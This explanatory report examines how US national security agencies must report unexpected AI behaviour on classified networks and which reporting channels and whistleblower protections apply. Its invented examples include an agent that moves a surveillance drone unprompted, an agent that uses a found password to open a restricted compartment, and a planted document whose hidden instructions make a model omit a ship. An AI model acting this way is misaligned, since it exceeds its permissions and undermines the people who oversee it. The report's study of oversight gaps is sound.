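# Oversight of AI in national security and who must be told when a system behaves unexpectedly

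## National security AI systems and the people responsible for them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort imagery, summarise reports, plan supply, defend computer networks and support decisions in combat. For years they mostly bought or built software designed for a single task. Since 2025 the United States Department of Defense has also bought access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, from companies that sell them to the public too. It has begun to put these models on networks that carry secret information.

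Any AI system can behave in ways its operators did not intend or expect, from crashing to competently doing work that nobody requested. In a civilian service, customers, journalists or a court may notice such anomalous behaviour. On a classified network, almost nobody outside the unit can, so control over the system depends on whether the person who saw the behaviour reports it and whether whoever receives the report can act. Most of the public record on these questions comes from the United States. Its defence department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, although Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, pointed out that a formal change of name requires an act of Congress.

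### What counts as a national security system

Federal information security law defines a national security system in section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2020). It must be an information system used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organisation on the agency's behalf. Such a system qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, or if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission. It also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

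The "critical to the mission" ground has an exception for routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The exception applies only to that ground, so a payroll program that falls outside the definition on an ordinary server would meet it inside a secret network.

An AI model's legal status therefore depends on how it is used. The same language model can be an office tool in one building and part of a national security system in another. The definition also covers systems that contractors operate on an agency's behalf, so it does not matter whose computers run the model.

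The main civilian rules on AI do not apply to AI that serves as a component of a national security system, as defined in statute. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued these rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. *Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which a reviewer who took no part in development must examine. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for unforeseen circumstances and stop using it if it does not meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

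Some exemptions also cover AI systems outside national security. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their uses of AI in the annual public inventory, and the intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact practices, even for systems unrelated to national security missions. A Defense Department tool that helps decide benefit claims would therefore have to meet the testing and monitoring rules, but the department would not have to list it in the public inventory.

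Until June 2026, the excluded systems were covered by the framework that accompanied the 2024 memorandum NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The framework applied to AI used as a component of a national security system, and every federal use of AI fell under either it or the OMB rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the framework and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate. The civilian rules can therefore affect AI on classified networks only as a template for another policy. Under the U.S. Code's *National security systems*, section 3557 of the same title, the head of the agency that operates or controls a national security system is responsible for its security.

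### The systems in use

The current wave of purchases began in July 2025, when the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract allows the department to spend up to $200 million.

GenAI.mil followed in December 2025, a web platform where military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini came first, and on 31 August 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, which xAI developed. Under the department's rating system for cloud services, all three models hold Impact Level 5 (IL5), which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data. By the end of August more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's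 *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. That figure does not show how many decisions rely on the models' output.

Some military AI systems do more than draft text. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, describes an agent (a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools) that cut one cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. His team also built an agent for spot reports, the short messages that inform officials of an event, and he said it saves about 18 minutes out of 20. Both figures come from the builders themselves. The spot-report agent matters for oversight because officials rely on these messages to learn what has happened, and a fault in the agent can distort them.

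On 1 May 2026 the War Department moved the same kind of technology onto classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. They are to deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Breaking Defense (2026) calls level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic is absent because of a dispute over limits on military use, which Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* described as unresolved in late October. Several of the eight firms are best known for chips or cloud computing, so the contractor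 that hosts a model may not be the developer that trained it, and an agency may have to tell both about a fault.

The public does not know what the agreements require when a system misbehaves. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Secretary of Defense on 6 July that the department had told Congress nothing about the contracts except that they allow all lawful operational use on classified systems. She asked for the full contract language, its safeguards, and the department's method for checking targeting information produced by AI (Warren, 2026). Warren writes as a critic, and committees she does not sit on may have received private briefings. Her letter is still good evidence that a senator with a direct interest in the contracts had not seen their terms two months after the announcement.

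### Classification and need-to-know

The networks at levels 6 and 7 restrict who can see information, including reports of faults. The United States classifies documents as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs the system, a reader needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning a determination that the person requires that particular information for an official task. For the most sensitive sources and programmes, agencies add compartments, each with its own list of admitted people, and even a general with a top secret clearance cannot read a compartment's files without being on its list.

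Suppose an analyst sees a model summarise an intercepted call that never took place. A useful report would include her prompt, the documents the model drew on, its answer and the system's log. If one of those documents belongs to a compartment, the report takes on the same restrictions, and the help desk, the chief AI officer's staff and the developer's engineers may all be unable to open it. She could remove the sensitive parts and report only that the model invented a source, but although that version could be shared widely, it would give an engineer little to work with.

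AI makes the problem harder because a system's output can be more sensitive than any of its inputs. MeriTalk's article includes an example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom. A system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans could infer which units will struggle over the next 60 days, an assessment that no single document contained. Lee's example is hypothetical and his company sells security products, but his reasoning is sound. The operator may therefore not know at first how highly to classify the evidence of a fault.

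The department concedes that its classification markings are often wrong. In a memorandum of 5 October 2026, reported by ExecutiveGov, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap "vital data in stovepipes". In an August notice, the Air Force acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification. Both texts concern documents in general, not AI faults, but a report of an AI fault goes through the same procedures.

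Federal guidance on AI and classified information has so far dealt with the danger that secrets leak out through the model. In Notice 2026-01 of 30 March, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) says that agency staff may not enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information. When an agency decides what a system may hold, ISOO advises it to involve the chief information officer, the chief information security officer, the staff who manage classification and controlled unclassified information, and technical staff. That list does not include commanders, programme managers or chief AI officers, and the notice contains no procedure for reporting a system that behaves unexpectedly.

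The notice also distinguishes "open" AI systems, which adapt to new inputs, from "closed" ones, whose behaviour stays fixed until someone changes it and whose output is largely predictable. ISOO gives pre-trained models without updates as an example of a closed system. The definition of "closed" fits a rule-based program much better than a large language model, which can give a surprising answer to a new prompt even when the model has not changed. An agency that took the "closed" label literally would expect too few anomalies.

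Need-to-know depends on a person's duties, so it does not always work against reporting. An official whose job includes receiving reports of AI faults has a claim to read them, while an official without that duty has to make a case for access. The decision about who must be told therefore also largely determines who is allowed to see the reports.

### Who might be told

Information about an anomaly on a national security system could reach ten kinds of recipient, including the operator who first sees the anomaly. They differ in what they can do with the information.

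| Recipient | What they can do with the information |
|---|---|
| Operator | Stop relying on the output, save the evidence and make the first report |
| Programme manager, who runs the system's purchase and upkeep | Order a repair, return to an earlier version or hold the contractor to its terms |
| Commander or agency head | Suspend the system in the unit or agency and change how staff use it |
| Chief AI officer | Compare reports from different programmes and advise the agency head |
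| Secretary of Defense | Restrict or withdraw the system across the whole department |
| National Security Adviser | Alert other agencies that use the same model and bring the matter to the President |
| President | Order every agency to stop, or change the policy |
| Inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog | Investigate independently of the programme's managers and report to the agency head and Congress |
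| Congressional committees | Question officials, withhold money or change the law |
| Developer | Look for the cause, change the model and warn other customers |

An operator who sees a system behave unexpectedly can halt only her own use of it. The Secretary can halt its use everywhere but depends on subordinates to report the problem. The developer is best placed to alter the model but, under NSPM-11, must not be able to make material changes to a system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Repairing the model itself therefore requires at least two parties to know of the fault, one inside government and one outside.

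The chief AI officer has less authority over national security systems than the title suggests. M-25-21 places that official close to the agency's leadership and assigns them oversight of high-impact AI, but neither provision covers national security systems, so any authority the officer has over a model on a secret network must come from another source.

### Four kinds of anomaly

Which of these people ought to hear of an anomaly depends partly on what went wrong. The examples below are invented.

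- Malfunction: the system breaks or returns plainly wrong results. After a software update, a planning tool swaps latitude and longitude.
- Gradual loss of performance: the system gets worse as the world moves away from its training data. A program that finds vehicles in aerial images misses a few more each week as snow covers the ground.
- Manipulation by an adversary: someone hostile changes what the system does. A foreign service plants a document containing hidden instructions, and a model that reads it leaves one ship out of its summaries.
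- Competent action outside instructions: the system works well, but does something nobody told it to do. An officer asks an agent for options for moving a surveillance drone, and the agent, which has permission to send commands, picks the best option and moves the drone.

Two official definitions cover these cases unevenly. The information security statute defines an "incident" as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of a system, or that violates or threatens to violate law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. The planted document fits this definition easily, and the faulty update fits if it corrupts data or puts the tool out of service. The vehicle finder's decline fits poorly because it breaks no rule and has no clear starting point. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" more broadly, as preparing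 for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance, data loss or spillage, including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks. This covers the update, the vehicle finder's decline in snow and the planted document.

The drone agent does not clearly fit either definition. Its performance did not degrade, it lost no data, and no adversary was involved. If it had used a stolen password, an officer could report a breach of security policy under the statute. But it stayed within the permissions its operators had given it, so a reporting officer would have to argue that an unrequested action is itself a violation. She may also see less reason to try, because the drone went to the right place and people usually notice malfunctions through bad results.

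A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require large AI contractors to disclose when their models evade safeguards, act autonomously without being prompted or engage in other "concerning" conduct, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. On a secret network, however, the operator is likely to see such behaviour first, and the company can report only what its own staff have the clearance and need-to-know to learn.

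## How a malfunction reaches senior officials under existing reporting rules

The public rules of the United States government appear to contain no general duty to report unexpected behavior by an AI system on a national security network. The replacement policy that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 may add one, since it must include "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy and a classified annex were both due by 3 September 2026, and the annex could contain a reporting duty that outsiders cannot read. NSPM-11 defines AI incident response, but none of its orders uses the term.

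An operator who sees an anomaly currently has to report it through a channel designed for something else, such as combat events, accidents, hacking or unlawful intelligence work. Seven channels could carry a report of an AI fault to senior officials, though one is unfinished.

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | First recipient | Highest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational event report (CJCSM 3150.03) | An event that senior leaders need to know about for timely operational decisions | About 15 minutes for events of national interest | Command post or operations centre | Secretary of Defense and President, through the National Military Command Center |
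| Mishap report (DoDI 6055.07) | Unplanned injury, illness or damage | Depends on severity and service | Supervisor or unit safety office | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Cyber incident report (CJCSM 6510.01B) | Intrusion, disruption, malicious software, policy breach or suspicious anomaly on a department network | Depends on category and impact | Supervisor, security officer or network defence provider | Office of the Secretary of Defense, through Cyber Command |
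| Incident report under NSPM-12 | Thresholds still to come | Still to come | Depends on each agency's policy | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) or one of three chief information officers |
| Intelligence oversight report (DoDD 5148.13) | Intelligence activity that may break a rule or cast doubt on the agencies' propriety | Immediately if serious or highly sensitive, otherwise quarterly | Supervisor or chain of command | Intelligence Oversight Board and President |
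| Contractor cyber report (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Cyber incident affecting a contractor's unclassified system that holds defence information | 72 hours from discovery | The department's reporting website | No senior official named |
| Contractor security report (32 CFR 117.8) | Loss or compromise of classified information, or a cyber incident on a contractor's classified system | Immediately for cyber incidents, promptly for confirmed losses | The company's security officer | The agency that supervises the company's security, or the FBI for suspected espionage |

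### Operational event reports

The armed forces use operational event reports, or OPREP-3s, to tell senior leaders quickly about events that may need a decision. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets the common rules in a manual, CJCSM 3150.03, and the services carry it out through their own orders. The Department of the Air Force instruction applies the manual to everyone from the Space Force to Civil Air Patrol volunteers.

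The most urgent report, PINNACLE, goes to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's round-the-clock operations room, when an event is of national-level interest. Semper Admin Portal's *Operations Event Incident Reporting*, an unofficial guide to Marine Corps procedure, puts the deadline at 15 minutes after the unit learns of the event. The Marine Corps' *MCO 3504.2A* sets a standard of 20 minutes for exercises that rehearse the same report. For significant events below that level, the order describes other reports, such as BEELINE and HOMELINE, which reach the Air Force chief of staff through the Air Force's operations centre.

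This is the fastest channel, but it carries only events that matter to operations. The main criterion in the Air Force version is "essential operational information for command and control". An agent that moved a surveillance drone without instructions could meet that test. A model that cited a nonexistent source in an intelligence summary probably would not, unless a commander had acted on the summary. A watch officer with only a few minutes and no training in AI often decides whether an event qualifies.

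Air Force rules also provide for Commander's Critical Information Reports, which cover events that fall short of an OPREP-3 but that a commander wants to hear about. A commander could add "any action by an AI agent that nobody requested" to the list of these events on their own authority. The requirement would apply only within that command, so two units that use the same agent could have different reporting duties.

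### Mishap reports

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), amended in 2019, governs accidents. A mishap is an unplanned event that injures people, makes them ill or damages property. The services grade mishaps by severity, and from October 2019 the top grade, Class A, covered those that caused at least $2.5 million of damage, a death or a permanent total disability. The first report normally goes to a supervisor or the unit's safety office, and serious cases go on to the service's safety centre. If a civilian employee dies in a work accident, the department must generally also notify the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety, within eight hours.

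Mishap investigators are unusually well placed to find causes because they can promise witnesses confidentiality in a safety investigation, which the services keep separate from any disciplinary one. An operator who had given an AI agent too many permissions could therefore say so with less fear of punishment.

Investigators act only after something has gone visibly wrong. If the drone agent had flown its aircraft into a hillside, they would have asked why the software acted without an order, but because the drone arrived safely, they would have no mishap to investigate, even though the agent behaved the same way. The services do collect reports of hazards and near misses, particularly in aviation, and an attentive crew could file one about the agent. Intelligence analysts who work at desks have no comparable tradition of reporting them.

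### Cyber incident reports

An AI fault on a military network is most likely to be reported under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (2012). The manual requires everyone who uses the Defense Department's networks, including contractors, to report suspicious activity to a supervisor, security officer, commander or network defence provider. The defence provider, an organisation that monitors a group of networks, enters the report in a shared database for Cyber Command, the military headquarters responsible for those networks. Commanders also receive separate reports on whether their systems can still support operations.

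Cyber Command passes summaries, trends and significant incidents to the Office of the Secretary of Defense "as required". Staff can therefore follow every reporting rule without an incident getting any further than the database. The manual also routes these summaries through Strategic Command, which Cyber Command left in 2018, so the reporting diagram is out of date.

What happens to a report depends on its category. The manual has ten, and these matter most for AI:

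- Categories 1 and 2: unauthorised access to a system, with administrator rights (1) or without them (2)
- Category 4: activity that denies, degrades or disrupts a system's normal functions
- Category 5: action or inaction by authorised users that exposes a system to more risk, such as failing to install a security patch
- Category 7: malicious software
- Category 8: suspicious activity still under investigation
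- Category 9: a suspicious event that proves to be non-malicious and fits nowhere else, such as a malfunction or a false alarm

If an event fits several categories, officials must choose the highest in a fixed ranking, which puts intrusions near the top and explained anomalies last. They cannot close a case while it remains in Category 8.

Category 9 explicitly includes malfunctions, but somebody has to find the event suspicious before it is reported. The planning tool that swapped latitude and longitude might look like sabotage and so be recorded in the database. The vehicle finder's slow decline would not arouse suspicion, so it could continue for months without a report.

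Intrusions, denial of service and malicious software also require an OPREP-3 when they affect the systems most important to the mission. Under the manual, the unit must send the first message with the information it has, without waiting to learn more. The importance ratings come from a scheme the department replaced in 2014, so an officer has to translate them for any system bought since then. A Category 9 malfunction does not require an OPREP-3 under this rule, however important the system is.

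### The new rule for national security systems

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June, reorganises cybersecurity for national security systems across the government, including those in civilian agencies. It orders new incident reporting standards in three steps of up to 60 days each. First, the director of the NSA, who is the National Manager for these systems, recommends standards with thresholds for mandatory reports. Next, the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body chaired by someone from the National Security Council staff, writes them into policy. The agencies then revise their own rules to match. If each step takes the full 60 days, the agencies will finish around 9 December 2026.

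Incidents above the thresholds will go to the National Manager or to the chief information officer for the defence department, the intelligence community or the federal government as a whole. The memorandum mentions AI only when it cites NSPM-11, and it does not define "incident". Its effect on AI therefore depends on the thresholds, which are not public. If they cover only compromises by an adversary, an AI agent that acts outside its instructions will not trigger a report. If they cover any unauthorised access, including by an AI agent, the NSA could notice similar behaviour across several agencies.

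The NSA director could also act on what he learned by issuing an emergency directive under NSPM-12 to the head of any agency. He may do so when a suspected threat, vulnerability or risk seriously endangers the information security of these systems. The directive can require any lawful action on a system, including one that a contractor operates for the agency. Unlike an order from the Secretary of Defense, it could reach the Department of Energy. But the memorandum forbids any implementing measure that would impede military or intelligence activities. An intelligence agency could cite that provision, and the accompanying duty to protect sources and methods, to withhold the details of a fault.

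Until the new standards take effect, agencies have to work out which older ones still bind them. NSPM-12 rescinded NSM-8, a 2022 memorandum under which agencies had reported compromises of these systems to the NSA. The committee had 90 days to decide which of the NSA's directives under NSM-8 to keep, and the NSA rescinds the others only after that.

### Intelligence oversight reports

Intelligence staff have a further channel for reporting work that may be improper. Department of Defense Directive 5148.13, issued in 2017, requires them to report two kinds of matter. A "questionable intelligence activity" is one they have reason to believe may violate the law, an executive order, a presidential directive or department policy. A "significant or highly sensitive matter" is one that could damage the reputation of the intelligence community or call the propriety of its activities into question,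 even if it violates no rule.

Staff normally report a questionable activity to their supervisor or chain of command, but they can also go to a lawyer, an inspector general or the department's oversight office. Serious questionable activities and all highly sensitive matters are reported immediately, and other questionable activities go into quarterly reports. The department's Senior Intelligence Oversight Official then reports to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small panel drawn from the President's outside advisers on intelligence. Under Executive Order 13462 of 2008, the board informs the President of activities that it believes may be unlawful and that the responsible officials are not adequately addressing. A report can reach the President without an operational emergency, but only if a staff member recognises a possible violation.

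In December 2024, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to review the directive and update it as appropriate to fit a new statute on the oversight official, according to notes on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal law. An update could change the deadlines or the recipients.

A report of an AI malfunction would start in a local oversight programme, and these programmes have had defects. *DOD Intelligence* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, counted more than 100 findings and recommendations for improving them from five years of inspections. The count does not measure how serious the defects were. GAO examined oversight of intelligence activities in general, and its headline findings do not focus on AI.

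The directive suits some AI faults much better than others. An intelligence officer would recognise the problem from her annual training if a model searched Americans' communications without authority, but if it misidentified a ship, she would probably call that an analytical error and correct it.

### What contractors must report

Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery under DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in defence contracts. According to Rich Selvidge of Redhawk Network Security, a company needs a digital credential called a medium assurance certificate to use the reporting site. A company that applies for one only after an incident may lose part of the 72 hours.

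The clause covers a contractor's unclassified systems that hold protected defence information, and incidents that affect the contractor's ability to provide support designated as operationally critical. A developer must report a break-in at its own offices if the intruder reached such information. If its model malfunctions on a secret network that the government runs, the developer usually has no duty to report it under this clause.

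Companies with a security clearance follow section 117.8 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations when they do classified work. When a company hears that someone may have lost or compromised classified information, it must immediately start an inquiry, and it must promptly report a confirmed case to the agency that supervises its security. Defence contractors must also immediately report cyber incidents on the classified systems they operate for the Department of Defense. Companies must report suspected espionage or sabotage to the FBI.

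These duties depend on who runs the system and who learns of the problem. A cloud company that hosts a model in its own classified data centre may have to report an incident that the model's developer never hears about and so cannot report. Neither rule requires a company to report behaviour just because it is unexpected, a gap that proposed duties on developers would address.

### An invented case

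In an invented case, an analyst in a military intelligence unit asks an AI agent on a top-secret network to find out who owns a cargo ship. While searching the shared folders, the agent finds a file in which an administrator has left the password to another account. It logs in with the password, opens a compartment outside its task and finds the owner's name. Its report is accurate. The analyst and her supervisor both happen to have access to that compartment, so neither reads anything they should not. The next day, the analyst checks the log to see where the name came from and discovers what the agent did.

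The cyber incident manual gives her the clearest duty to report. Category 2 covers unauthorised access without administrator rights, including access to information or account credentials. If the password belonged to an administrator's account, Category 1 would apply. Neither definition requires a human intruder, bad intent or damage.

Under the manual, an event that fits both Category 2 and Category 5 is recorded as Category 2. Her supervisor therefore couldn't make this event a Category 5 just by arguing that the agent is an authorised user that broke a rule. Need-to-know depends on the task, and nobody had decided that this task required the compartment. That answers the stronger argument he could make, that nobody gained unauthorised access because the agent was working for an analyst who had access to the compartment. A working password isn't permission either, since someone who uses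 a stolen one is still an intruder.

Because the network carries compartmented intelligence, the report would take a separate route. Defence intelligence organisations report to the Defense Intelligence Agency, while the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handle reports from their own staff. Defence members of the intelligence community also report directly to the community's incident response centre. The centre must pass every such report to Cyber Command, so under the rules the analyst's discovery should arrive there whichever agency handles it.

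The manual's instructions for responding to an incident are poorly suited to AI agents. Under these instructions, people who detect an incident should step away from the computer, touch nothing, and leave it on. This preserves evidence, including working memory that a shutdown might erase, but it also lets a running agent use the password again. An administrator could disable the password remotely, but only if someone tells them at once.

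After a Category 1 or 2 intrusion, technicians must rebuild the affected system from trusted copies of its software, which removes whatever an intruder installed. If that software includes the agent, the rebuild restores the same model, which may do the same thing with the next password it finds unless someone also changes its instructions or permissions.

The rules bring in counterintelligence investigators, who receive reports of at least Category 1 and 2 incidents. They would be useful here because someone could have tampered with the agent even if the report is accurate. A foreign service might have planted the file to learn whether the agent would use it. Once the investigators ruled that out, the case would probably become less urgent. The manual usually reserves a formal review for incidents that were large, badly handled, severely damaging or a matter for law enforcement, and only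 the last is an obvious reason for one here.

The unit may also have to send an OPREP-3, depending on how important the system is. If forces in the field rely on it, a Category 2 intrusion requires one as soon as possible. If the system is used for routine research, the watch officer would have to decide whether the event was essential operational information. The name and the report were both correct, so a commander would have little to decide. The unit has no mishap to report, since the agent injured nobody and damaged nothing.

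The intelligence oversight channel might apply. The agent was doing intelligence work when it opened a compartment in breach of access rules, so the analyst has reason to believe that her unit's activity violated policy. An oversight officer could reply that this was a routine security lapse, and that the directive exists to catch improper collection and use of intelligence. That reply would be much weaker if the compartment held Americans' communications. If many units used the same agent, the analyst could also argue that its behaviour threatened protected information across the intelligence community. That would make it a highly sensitive matter, which would have to be reported up the chain immediately.

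Under the rules on classified information, security staff would focus on the administrator, who carelessly left a password in a shared folder. Executive Order 13526 defines security violations and infractions as knowing, wilful or negligent acts, terms that easily cover his mistake but are hard to apply to software. There was no leak in this case. If the supervisor had lacked access to the compartment and the agent's report had included its contents, the analyst would also have had to report a possible unauthorised disclosure.

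The contractor clause with the 72-hour deadline does not apply to a classified government network. If a contractor operates the system, section 117.8 could require an immediate cyber incident report. If the company only supplied the model, its duty to report would depend on whether a cleared employee learned of the event and whether the event counted as a compromise of classified information. The duty to report under NSPM-12 will depend on the new thresholds.

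The most likely record is a Category 2 entry about a badly stored password. Security staff would change the password, warn the administrator and close the case. Everyone would have followed the reporting rules, yet the Secretary of Defense and other units using the same agent might never learn that the agent uses passwords it finds.

### When someone stops a report

If the supervisor decides that an accurate report cannot be an incident and tells the analyst to drop it, she can first bypass him within the same channels. The cyber manual allows her to report to a security officer or the network defence provider, and the intelligence oversight directive allows her to go to a lawyer or the oversight office. She does not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing to do any of this.

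An employee who thinks that someone is suppressing a malfunction report can go to the inspector general of the Department of Defense, her own agency or the intelligence community, depending on her employer. She has to use a secure channel and include only what the recipient is authorized to see. If she told a journalist or an uncleared lawyer about a classified compartment, she would lose the protection of the whistleblower laws and could face prosecution.

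The law has a special procedure for an "urgent concern", which includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The analyst's case might fail at the first step, because an inspector general could reasonably doubt that one accurate report about a ship amounts to a serious or flagrant problem.

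A complaint may not reach Congress even if an inspector general finds it credible. In August 2019 the inspector general of the intelligence community judged a complaint about the President's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it for several weeks after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the statutory definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it only after a public dispute. A complaint about an AI agent would be unlikely to attract as much public attention.

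The rules against reprisal cover more than urgent concerns. Section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code protects employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies who disclose what they reasonably believe to be gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, a violation of any law, rule or regulation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can go to a supervisor in their chain of command, the head of their agency or an inspector general, among others. A related provision forbids agencies to take away a security clearance in retaliation.

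These protections are strongest when the suppressed report was mandatory. If the supervisor blocked a Category 2 report, the analyst can point to a rule that he broke. If the vehicle-finding program gets worse and he declines to pass that on, she may have no rule to cite, and would have to show gross mismanagement or a specific danger to safety. The lack of a general duty to report AI anomalies therefore also weakens protection for people who report them anyway.

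The applicable law depends on a person's role, so two people who see the same log entry may need advice from different lawyers. Members of the armed forces are covered by section 1034 of title 10. The main statute for employees of defence contractors, section 4701 of the same title, excludes disclosures about the intelligence agencies' activities, so a contractor who works for the NSA has to rely on the intelligence provisions.

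An employee who suffers reprisal and has exhausted her agency's own review can ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend a remedy, but the agency head decides whether to adopt it. Contractors have less protection in practice, because an agency can ask their company to replace them without giving much of a reason. Anonymity offers little help to employees or contractors, because a supervisor can guess who complained if only a dozen people have access to a compartment.

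Officials above inspectors general can also block their investigations or dismiss them. The Secretary of Defense can stop his department's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence and operational matters if he considers this necessary for national security, although the inspector general must then inform Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

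## The view that the chain of command should answer for AI

Under current United States policy, the officials who command the users of national security AI are also responsible for the AI. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. On this view, an operator who sees a model misbehave should tell her commander, who fixes the problem or reports it to his own superior, as he would with a faulty radio or a lieutenant's mistake.

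### The case for relying on commanders

Supporters of this view can argue that the chain of command is accountable to voters. The President appoints the Secretary of Defense, who directs the commanders, and voters can remove a President whose forces misuse AI but not a review board. A board also gives everyone an excuse if a system it approved later misidentifies a target, because the commander can point to the approval and the board can point to how the commander used the system. An officer who alone is responsible for the result has a strong reason to learn how the system behaves before relying on it.

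Commanders can also act on the reports they receive. If an AI agent moves a surveillance drone that nobody told it to move, the commander can revoke the agent's permission to send commands within minutes, while an adviser outside the chain of command would have to persuade someone else to do so. The commander usually has the clearance and need-to-know to read the full report, so nobody has to remove details that might explain the fault.

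The administration puts most weight on speed. In NSPM-11, it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that held back adoption while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 announced "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, argued in October that falling behind would increase the risks from adversaries and that leading would make them easier to address.

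In a memo signed on 28 September, Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone equipment. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is a fair point, since a tested jammer does not help a base under attack if its use of a radio frequency has not been approved.

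But the argument for speed applies to approvals, which come before a system enters service. Anomaly reports come afterwards and take little time beyond the writing. A report could lead someone to suspend the system, but on this view that decision belongs to the commander anyway. Someone could therefore accept the argument for speed and still want a strict duty to report.

Supporters also want to keep control of military systems away from the companies that supply them. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that the NSPM-11 rule against unapproved changes to a model also bars a company from switching it off, even if the company has safety concerns about how the military is using it. Nobody elected the company's executives, and a model that stopped working in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. If a company cannot withdraw a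 misbehaving model on its own authority, someone in government has to make that decision, and must be told about the misbehaviour to do so.

The January strategy memo took a similar approach to contracts, calling for language that permits "any lawful use". The department, not the vendor, would then decide how to use a model within the law. Such language settles what officials may ask a model to do, but it does not help when an agent does something nobody asked for.

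### What NSPM-11 requires

The memorandum sets out its policy under four headings, which it calls pillars:

- Adoption: agencies look for missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies use commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
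- Assurance: agencies test their systems and make sure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The limit on what vendors may do comes under this heading.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This definition best fits the drone agent. If an officer could see the agent's commands and cancel them, the system would be controllable even if the agent sometimes overstepped. The definition does not specify who monitors the system or who decides that correction is needed.

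Some programmes may not have decided whether anyone will monitor their systems after deployment. In a GAO survey published in October, three of ten officials building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once deployed, KJZZ reports. If nobody monitors a system, the commander answerable for it would learn of an anomaly only by luck. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and the answers may improve because some were at an early stage.

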